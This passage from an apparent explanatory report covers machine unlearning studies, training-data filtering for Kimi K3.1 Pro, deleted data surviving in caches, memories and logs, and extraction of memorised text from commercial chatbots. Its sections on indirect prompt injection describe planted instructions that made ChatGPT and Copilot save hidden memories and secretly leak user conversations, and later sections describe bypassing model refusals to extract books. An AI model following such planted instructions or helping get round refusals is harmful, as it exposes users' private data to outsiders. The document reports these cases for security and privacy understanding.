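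For each removed fact, the researchers asked the unlearned model about related statements that might connect the fact's two entities in up to three steps. The model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". The researchers kept a statement if the model said yes and was reasonably sure, which they measured by the entropy of its probabilities for the three answers. They then gave these statements to a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and told it to use no other knowledge. o4-mini scored how well the statements supported the removed fact, from 0 (no support) to 5 (near certainty).

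The final measure compares the judge's scores before and after unlearning:

effectiveness = average of (score before − score after) ÷ score before

If the score for a fact falls from 5 to 2, the effectiveness is 0.6. A value of 1 means nothing supports the fact any more, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. The team also calculated a direct version, for which they gave the judge only the model's answer about the removed fact. To check for side effects, they measured how many of the model's answers about 2,000 neighbouring facts stayed the same.

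The table shows five of the 40 combinations. The SCRUB method pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on forgotten facts and keeps them close on others.

| Model and method | Direct test | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB, questions, whole model | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Llama, NPO, questions, added weights | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
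| Llama, NPO, sentences, added weights | 0.18 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Qwen, SCRUB, questions, whole model | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |
| Qwen, NPO, sentences, added weights | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94% |

Unlearning looked less effective in all 40 combinations when the evaluation counted related facts. Wei and colleagues emphasise the relative drop, which was at least 20% in most cases and more than 30% in over half. These percentages can exaggerate the effect where the model had forgotten very little, as in one case where a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. The median absolute drop is about 0.08, though it reached 0.30 for SCRUB on Llama.

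The side effects support Shumailov and colleagues' point about zebras. No combination that left at least 80% of neighbouring answers unchanged scored above 0.59 with related facts included. The eight combinations that scored higher each changed more than a quarter of the neighbouring answers.

Even the 0.59 result may have involved more unintended loss than the table shows. That version of Llama kept only about 6% of the statements that had supported the removed facts. These were separate facts that nobody had asked to remove, and the researchers left them out of the check on neighbouring answers.

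### How much a user could infer

In an example from Wei and colleagues, unlearning lowered a model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model's output still included the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the removed fact from these two claims.

The inference is a good guess rather than a proof, since a company may own many buildings by different architects. The judge was also given the target fact and only had to decide whether the evidence supported it. A user who didn't know the answer would have to ask the right questions and draw the right conclusion from the replies. In a check on 50 facts, the judge's scores closely matched those of three PhD students, but the students also knew the target fact. The study therefore shows that the evidence is still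 in the model, but is less informative about how often someone would discover the fact from it.

The study also does not include a model retrained without the removed facts. A model never trained on text naming Brookfield Place's designer might still have been trained on text naming its owner, which would allow the same guess. Some of what Wei and colleagues count as ineffective unlearning would therefore be acceptable under the retraining standard, though that makes no difference to a person who wants the fact to stay hidden.

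All the test facts came from public reference works. A private person's details usually have fewer connections inside the model, but an application can supply more. Suppose one document in the charity's index says the choir rehearses at its director's home, and another gives the postcode of the rehearsal venue. Neither document gives Holt's home address, and a search for her name might not find the second. If the chatbot retrieves both, it can infer where she lives.

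Weak clues can also help reveal removed information. When Wei and colleagues counted only statements about which the model was very confident, unlearning looked more effective, so the less certain statements had been contributing to the inference. They give the example of a chief executive whose position someone could guess from references to overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing decisions, even if no document states it.

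### Using information that the user supplies

A developer could try to prevent reintroduction by making the model unable to use the removed information at all, but this would also block legitimate uses. For example, Holt might paste in an old letter that contains her postcode and ask the chatbot to draft a change-of-address notice. The model should be able to copy the postcode from the letter, even though it should not be able to produce the postcode otherwise.

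In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning often damages a model's ability to use the removed information when the prompt supplies it. They used six methods to remove 5% of the TOFU benchmark's data on fictional authors from two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. They then asked each model about the removed authors, once without help and once with the correct answer in the prompt. With the answer in the prompt, unlearning reduced Gemma's performance by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method.

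In one example, the prompt said that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. After NPO, the model answered Tokyo. After representation misdirection (RMU), it produced meaningless fragments.

Peng and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Neither of the usual two terms, the penalty on forgotten answers and the reward for retained ones, covers what the model should do when the forgotten answer is in front of it, so the penalty can spread to that case. Their remedy is to add a third term and minimise

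−λ<sub>f</sub> · *L*<sub>f</sub> + λ<sub>r</sub> · *L*<sub>r</sub> + λ<sub>c</sub> · *C*

Here *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>r</sub> are the losses on the forget set and the retain set, and the λ values weight the terms. The new term, *C*, uses questions from the forget set with the answers supplied as context:

*C* = average of KL(*p*<sub>new</sub>(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>original</sub>(· | *q*, *c*))

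The expression *p*(· | *q*, *c*) stands for the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies, given question *q* and context *c*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The term therefore trains the new model to respond to supplied information as the original did.

The researchers added it to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted predictions for the forgotten text instead of simply penalising it. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. If unlearning succeeds, the score should be low without context and high with it.

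| Model and method | Without context: standard → with new term | With the answer in context: standard → with new term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The new term helped RMU most. Models trained with RMU had almost always failed to use answers supplied in context, but with the new term they used nearly all of them and still revealed almost nothing without context. Their general performance fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57 on Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.57 on Qwen. With NPO, the new term brought back a little of the forgotten information, raising the score without context by 0.06 on both models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave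 developers to decide which side matters more.

Most of these tests put the exact answer in the prompt, which makes the task close to copying. The improved models also did much better than the standard ones when the answer was in a longer, noisy passage or next to conflicting statements, although their scores fell. Peng and colleagues did not test long conversations or answers spread over several documents.

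The new term could also weaken removal, because it trains the model to imitate the original, which still retains the forget set. If the original adds a detail from the forget set that the context does not mention, the training rewards the new model for adding it too. The low scores without context suggest that this had little effect on ordinary questions, but they do not replace an audit of the model's probabilities like the one by Hu and colleagues.

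### Reconciling the two aims

Peng and colleagues' new term comes close to making Shumailov and colleagues' formula a training goal. Peng and colleagues want an unlearned model to behave like the original when the prompt supplies the missing information, which is the behavior Shumailov and colleagues warn about. However, Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless but protected content, such as a book chapter or a user's own records, while Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with knowledge that nobody should get help with.

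The results also complicate Shumailov and colleagues' expectation that imperfect unlearning would make reintroduction an even greater problem. An exactly unlearned model should have no trouble reading "Karachi" in a prompt, but the standard RMU model on Gemma scored 0.00 even when the prompt contained the answer. The damage from an approximate method can therefore block reintroduction, at least on small models and in tests like these.

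A developer might welcome that for hazardous knowledge, but it would be a nuisance for Holt's postcode, because the chatbot would fail when she pasted in her own letter. A model usually can't distinguish a postcode's owner from a charity employee or a stranger who supplies it, so the developer has to choose between the two behaviours in advance for each kind of removed material.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removal before training

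Developers can also leave material out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, but kept general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights and did not want an openly available model to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks.

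Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company left security material out of two later stages of training, mid-training and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success). Anything Kimi K3 had learned about security during its initial training could still be in Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

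Moonshot tested the effect on tasks that required a model to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Leaving out the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered version had improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the released model still improved on it by 47.7. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

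This is what we would expect from Shumailov and colleagues' argument. Exploiting a flaw requires an understanding of how programs work, which a coding model also needs for ordinary programming. Moonshot removed some exploit-related material but kept general coding knowledge, which may correspond to "big" and "striped" in the tiger example.

The result doesn't prove that the model rebuilt the skill from general knowledge, however. The extra training may have helped Kimi K3 use security knowledge it already had, or the filtering may have missed relevant material. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, as Maier explains, so some of what it needed was in the context window. To separate these possibilities, Moonshot would have to compare models trained with and without security material from the start, and vary how much help the test gave them.

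The result is also weak evidence about private facts. Hacking is a skill, and a model can improve at it by practising related tasks, but practice at reading maps would not teach a model which house is Holt's. If Moonshot had left the choir's contact page out of all its training data, and no other document gave her postcode, the model could not have learned that it was hers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the released model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. This confirms that the released model is highly capable despite the filtering, but it does not show how much the filtering achieved, because the comparison did not include the unfiltered version.

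## Deleted records that survive outside the model

Unlearning and filtering the training data don't remove the grant application from the charity's search index or delete the note that a chatbot saved about Maren Holt's delivery. Sometimes an ordinary question is enough to retrieve these copies, and sometimes somebody has to plant an instruction that the chatbot reads and follows.

### How copies outlive the original

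A chatbot's software usually prepares a retrieval index in advance, because searching every file for each question would be slow. It cuts the documents into passages and stores a copy of each. Later searches usually read these copies without opening the original files. If the charity deletes Holt's application from its document folder, its passages stay in the index until someone removes them or the software next compares the index with the folder. Until then, the chatbot may even cite the deleted file.

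Web search engines also keep copies of pages in a cache. A chatbot that relies on a search engine may read the cached copy instead of the live page, and the page's owner doesn't control the cache. Chatbots can have caches of their own. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes one in ChatGPT. When the researchers asked about a web page that ChatGPT had already opened, it answered without visiting the page again.

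Summaries are harder to clean up because they can keep a fact without its original wording. A chatbot might condense a long conversation to "the choir's director lives in the last house before the old mill". A search for the director's postcode, "QX4 7ZJ", would not find that sentence, but anyone who read it could find the house.

### Microsoft Copilot and private GitHub repositories

The clearest published case began in August 2024, when researchers at Lasso, a company that sells security tools for AI, saw a LinkedIn post alleging that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which the owner can make public or private. If the allegation was true, the code would have been in the model's weights.

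Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains instead that the repository in the post had once been public, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it then. ChatGPT, which used Bing for web searches, made up plausible contents based on the repository's name.

Lasso then found that Bing listed one of its own private repositories, which its staff had briefly made public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but produced none of the code. Microsoft Copilot returned the contents from when the repository was public. Both chatbots used Bing, but apparently only Copilot could read the cached text as well as the search listing.

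To estimate the scale, Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024. It checked which ones GitHub no longer showed and looked for those in Bing's cache. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The data included more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

These figures describe Bing's cache. Lasso does not report asking Copilot about all 20,580 repositories, so the number Copilot would have returned is unknown. The total also combines deleted repositories with ones made private, because GitHub shows outsiders the same error for both.

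Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024, according to its press release (Lasso, 2025). Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but still removed the links to cached pages from Bing's search results and closed the site that served them. Lasso's two accounts differ on how long this took. Its research report gives two weeks, but the press release dates the change to January 2025.

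Microsoft's change stopped people from reading the cached copies, but Copilot could still read them. On January 14, 2025, after the change, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that GitHub no longer showed, and Copilot returned code from it. The repository had contained a tool central to a lawsuit filed by Microsoft. Microsoft had blocked one way of reading the copies without deleting them, much as a developer who suppresses a fact in a model leaves it in the weights.

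Lasso could not see inside Copilot, so it inferred how Copilot got the code. The inference is convincing because Bing did hold cached copies of such repositories, and a model is unlikely to memorise working code from an obscure repository that was public only briefly. But a user who saw only the reply could not tell whether the code came from the model's weights or Bing's cache. The LinkedIn post shows how easily people can mistake a retrieval problem for a training problem.

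Lasso advised the affected organisations to cancel any exposed keys, which would make the surviving copies useless. Most personal details, such as a date of birth or a diagnosis, cannot be cancelled, although Holt's old postcode became less sensitive when she moved.

### Files and memories in ChatGPT

Chatbot users can usually delete the copies of a record in their account, but they have to know where the copies are. Suppose Holt uploads an order form for sheet music to ChatGPT and later deletes the conversation. If ChatGPT saved the file separately, it stays until she deletes that copy too, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If she had uploaded the form as reference material for a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, OpenAI would keep it until someone deleted the custom GPT.

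Connected apps leave copies too. If ChatGPT found the postcode in Holt's email, disconnecting the account would stop it from looking there again, but her earlier conversations would still contain whatever it had already used.

One of ChatGPT's memory settings, "Don't mention this again", is close to suppression. OpenAI says it reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the chat, file or email the information came from. That may be enough for a user who only wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning a former partner.

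When Tenable examined ChatGPT in 2025, the application added all saved memories to the developer's hidden instructions, so the model received them before each reply, whether or not they were relevant. OpenAI now describes a system in which ChatGPT looks for details that seem relevant. This could make a forgotten copy harder to notice. Holt's old postcode, for example, might not appear until she asked about a delivery months later.

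It is also difficult to check whether the postcode has gone. ChatGPT can show a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalised reply, but that list may be incomplete. The postcode's absence from both is only weak evidence that it has gone.

### Deleted chats in logs and on phones

A court can stop a company from deleting its logs. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs preserved as possible evidence. On May 13, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

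Four months earlier, Wang had refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything. She had asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, but by May the company still had not said it would. OpenAI asked a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Stein refused on June 26. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

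OpenAI kept deleted chats from users of its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans, according to Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI had been keeping the chats since mid-May but did not tell users until June 5, about three weeks later.

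OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside. The main exception was for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs.

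Lightcap wrote that OpenAI stored the logs in a separate system, that only a small legal and security team could access them, and that the company could use them only to meet legal obligations. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 was wrong to think it would be gone within 30 days, but if Lightcap's description was accurate, ChatGPT could not search the preserved logs and no later model would train on them. The logs might still reach someone by another route, such as a security breach or a further court order.

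Deleted chats can also survive on a user's own device. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes ORISA, a forensic tool from Georgia Tech researchers that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running on an Android phone instead of a company's servers. In one experiment, ORISA recovered 26 facts that a user had shared, while the original chat session had access to only 14. The other 12 may have dropped out of the session's context window but left traces on the phone.

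The tool can also restart the chatbot with some of its earlier knowledge, so deleted information becomes available to the model again. But an investigator needs forensic access to the phone's data, and the result does not show that anyone could recover deleted conversations this way from cloud services such as ChatGPT.

### How indirect prompt injection works

An ordinary question retrieves a surviving copy only if the application's search happens to match that copy. In indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document can make an assistant look for things its user never asked about. This works because of how the application presents text to the model.

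The model reads everything in the context window as one sequence of tokens. Developers usually mark where each part begins, and they train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over text from a document. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model tend to follow that priority. The model has no separate channel for commands, so a sentence in a grant application can affect its behaviour in the same way as one from the charity's employee.

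Databases once had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024), a collection of flaws he found in commercial products, points out that developers have no equally dependable fix for prompt injection. A language model has to read the document to summarise it, and whatever it reads can influence what it does next.

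An outsider can steal private data this way only if the assistant reads text that the outsider controls, has access to the data and can send it out. A tool that summarises web pages but cannot open the user's mail, files or memories has little private data to leak. An assistant that can search every file in a company but cannot send anything outside might show an employee the wrong record, but it could not pass that record to the outsider.

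Private data often leaves a chatbot through an ordinary feature, such as displaying links or images from other websites or sending an email. Rehberger lists eleven products, from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which automatically loaded images could carry private data to an outside server. Vendors responded by restricting these features. Amazon, for example, stopped one of its assistants from displaying links, and the makers of another tool made it ask for confirmation before sending an email.

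Some applications also label their sources and limit what the assistant can do in response to untrusted text. This helps if the labels are right, but Chang and colleagues note that an attacker may work inside the organisation or take over a source the application trusts. Blocking untrusted text altogether would be too strict, because users often want the assistant to act on outside information, such as the date in an invitation.

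An injection cannot retrieve Holt's postcode from a store that no longer contains it, so a complete deletion protects her whatever the assistant reads. Injection makes an incomplete deletion more dangerous. The old grant application might stay in the charity's index for years without being retrieved because no employee asks about anything close to it, but an injected instruction that mentions the choir could lead the assistant to it.

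### Instructions saved to memory

An injected instruction normally stops working once the document containing it leaves the context window. But if the instruction leads the assistant to save a note to memory, the application may add that note to later conversations, even if the user never opens the document again.

The note may also look more trustworthy than the document did. Chang and colleagues warn that a malicious rule from an untrusted document can later re-enter the context window as trusted guidance, because the application now retrieves it from the user's memories. Limiting only what untrusted documents can do would therefore not stop the rule, so the developer also has to control what the assistant may save and how the application uses those notes later.

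OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory in 2024, and Rehberger soon found that websites, documents and images could make it save false memories without the user's approval. In demonstrations, one planted memory made ChatGPT secretly pass on the user's later conversations, and another made it refuse to answer any further questions.

By the time Tenable published its findings in November 2025, OpenAI had separated web browsing from personal data. A second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, read web pages and had no access to the user's memories. But the main model read SearchGPT's output as part of the conversation. An instruction could therefore pass from a web page through SearchGPT to the main model, which had access to the memories.

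Tenable reported seven vulnerabilities and techniques to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them. In one test, the user only asked a question, and ChatGPT found the researchers' page through a web search. In another, ChatGPT saved an instruction to memory that made it leak private information in every later reply. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o, an older model, but confirmed that several of the other flaws also affected GPT-5.

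The security company Varonis identified a comparable flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on August 18, 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data on a Single Link Click*. When the researchers asked Copilot to summarise a web page they had prepared, it returned a normal summary and silently saved hidden instructions from the page to its memory. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against real users before the patch.

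According to an account from United Nations University, the planted instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. They were stored with the user's own Copilot memories, which Copilot consulted whenever the user signed in, so changing the password did not remove them. The only reliable way to clear them was to review and reset the memory by hand. Similarly, a patch that blocks new instructions would not necessarily remove those already stored.

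Varonis found other ways to reach private data in Copilot, which Microsoft also fixed. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes one that exposed the user's name, location and details of events from their chat history after one click on a link, and continued after the user closed the chat. Another used prompt injection to reach a user's inbox and stored files in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software. Microsoft rated its severity 10 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*.

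### Which cases needed an injection

In its guidance, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes between assistants that return more from their private sources than anyone intended and assistants that someone manipulates into doing so. The main cases fall into similar groups, but they also differ in whether anyone had tried to remove the data.

| Case | What brought the data out | Had someone tried to remove it? |
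|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories in Copilot | An ordinary question | Yes |
| ChatGPT's memories and chat history | An injection | Not in the reported tests |
| Instructions planted in Copilot's memory | An injection | Not in the reported tests |
| Chats that OpenAI kept under the court order | Nothing reported; OpenAI kept them apart from ChatGPT | Yes |
| Deleted chats on Android phones | Forensic access to the phone | Yes |

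The injection tests targeted information that the applications were still supposed to hold. They showed that an outsider could reach memories, chat histories and mail, so a copy that a deletion had missed there would probably have been exposed too. This is an inference, because none of the tests recovered data that a user or company believed it had deleted. Such data did resurface in the GitHub case, which required no injection.

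The two kinds of case can look the same to the user. Tenable's web-search test also started with an innocent question, but a web page had added instructions to the context window without the user's knowledge. Copilot, in contrast, returned the GitHub code because Lasso asked for it. An engineer investigating such an incident therefore needs a record of everything the model read, as well as the user's question. Even a perfect defence against injection would not have kept the GitHub repositories private, but deleting Bing's copies would have removed the source that Copilot apparently used.

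## What has been shown in deployed chatbots

Most of the unlearning experiments described so far used open models with about 2 to 13 billion weights, and many used invented people. Commercial chatbots usually run on models with secret weights, behind filters that outsiders cannot inspect. To show that one of them has revealed something its developer removed from the model, researchers need evidence that the model contained the information, that the chatbot could be made to state it, and that the developer believed it was gone. If ChatGPT gave a stranger Maren Holt's old postcode, that would prove only that the chatbot could be made to state it. The postcode might have come from a web search, and OpenAI might never have tried to remove it.

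### What companies do when someone asks for removal

Holt could ask OpenAI to stop her postcode from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, she would have to prove her identity, link to chats that mention the postcode and explain why it is, for example, inaccurate or no longer appropriate. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. If it agrees, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's responses, but it doesn't explain how and mentions no change to the model's weights.

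OpenAI also tries to keep personal data out of its models. As of August 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it excluded websites that collect personal details, removed duplicates and used a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal information before training. It then trained its models to refuse requests for private details, even those available online. For personal information that still enters the models, it offers removal "from model outputs".

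In 2024 OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide and completed 739,248 of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Users can make such requests in ChatGPT to delete their own data, so the total doesn't measure how many facts were removed from a model.

Anthropic asks people to report any response from Claude that contains their personal data, preferably with the prompt and a screenshot. It considers each case under local law. Anthropic does not link personal data in its training material to particular people, which limits its ability to find what it has about someone. It warns that requests about its training data can be complex to act on.

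Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people covered by certain privacy laws can object to the use of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. Google doesn't describe how it makes the correction.

Meta lets people object to the use of their data for training. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), explains that an objection affects only future training. The authority says current technology cannot remove the influence of someone's data from a model already trained on it. Meta warns objectors that it may still use information about them that other people post, so a singer's public message about a rehearsal at Holt's house could still end up in the training data. Redact, a privacy-software vendor, quotes Meta as offering no way to "access, download, correct or delete"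 personal information from third parties.

According to their own descriptions of how they handle these requests, OpenAI blocks outputs, Meta excludes data from later training, and Anthropic and Google review individual responses without committing to a method. None of the four companies reports using machine unlearning or changing a model's weights in any other way, though they might do so without disclosing it.

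A company that wanted to use unlearning would first have to find out what personal facts its model holds about someone. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, points out that existing methods assume the developer already has this information. Staufer's test covers 243 kinds of personal fact and compares the probability a model gives to a true fact about someone with the probabilities of false alternatives, across several wordings. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, the larger models held more facts, and the models held more about people with a larger presence on the web. A model is therefore less likely to hold facts about a choir director with one contact page than about a politician, but the earlier findings on rare text mean that a developer can't rule it out.

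### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it could not write "David Mayer". The chat ended with an error when it tried. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same result for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

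ZME Science reports that OpenAI told the Guardian one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer". In another statement, which Mind Matters quotes, OpenAI said ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. The company soon fixed the problem with Mayer's name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names still caused errors and that OpenAI did not explain why.

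Some users suspected that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he denied requesting it. ChatGPT would also discuss him as "David de Rothschild", and failed only when it began to write "David Mayer". This looks like a filter that stops the reply when a particular name appears, without changing the model or the information stored in it.

Such a filter is crude. It affected everyone called David Mayer, including a historian. Because the error appeared only for certain names, anyone could work out who was on the list, and people publicly guessed at what the others on it had wanted to hide.

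The people on the list of blocked names may not have wanted to hide anything. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation over something ChatGPT generated, and about a month later a Techdirt reader noticed that his name broke the chatbot. A defamation complaint is about a false statement, so OpenAI may have been blocking something ChatGPT made up, with no true information to forget. Legal threats don't fully explain the list, because an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, found no block on Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

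### Training text from ChatGPT in 2023

The evidence that commercial models hold particular text is much stronger. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) uses "extraction" for cases where a model reproduces memorised text. Researchers count a match only if it is long enough to rule out coincidence, usually at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

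Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, helped to establish the 50-token threshold for treating matching text as memorized. They compared news articles with older web text that could not have copied them, and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations. They doubled that length to be safe.

The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. In ordinary use it seemed to reveal almost no training data, as only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a 50-token passage that matched public web text. But an unusual kind of prompt made it stop replying like a chatbot and produce text that resembled its training data. For about $200 in fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These passages included parts of novels,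 computer code and the contact details of dozens of people.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in that text. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% had a match in the text, while the other 420 or so had none.

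Some of those details were probably invented, but others may have come from pages missing from the collection. When the team searched the web by hand for another 494 outputs, it found matches for 150, while the collection had matches for only 70.

A simpler test gave the most useful result for judging claims that data has been removed. The researchers took 1,000 long passages that the chat model had already produced, gave it the beginning of each and checked whether it would supply the last 50 tokens. It reproduced them exactly only 3.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, did so 75% of the time. This kind of test would therefore have missed over 90% of the passages that the chat model was already known to have memorised.

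The team told OpenAI about the problem on August 30, 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for helping to mitigate it. But blocking one kind of prompt does not remove the text it exposed, and Nasr and colleagues doubted that chat training had removed it either. The technique did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from newer models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. For each book, they gave the model a short opening passage and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

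The team counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
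| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row describes one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Claude reproduced at least 94% of three other books (George Orwell's *1984* and two that are out of copyright), but most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced amounted to about 3,700 words.

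As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. None could continue it even roughly, so it is very unlikely that the models were reconstructing the other books from their opening passages and general writing skill.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first Harry Potter chapter. When the researchers started from later chapters and retried after refusals, they could obtain text that the first procedure had missed. The refusal had therefore stopped the model before it output everything it had memorized from the book.

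The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Withdrawing a model prevents users from extracting a book from it, but its successor may also contain a copy.

These tests used the companies' interfaces for software developers, where the team could adjust settings that users of the ordinary apps can't. They show what the models held and what a paying developer could obtain from them, but are weaker evidence of what someone might come across in the ChatGPT or Gemini app.

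### The dispute over fine-tuned models

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) challenges both statements. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of copyrighted books not used in the fine-tuning. The paper reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, even when fine-tuned only on novels by a different author.

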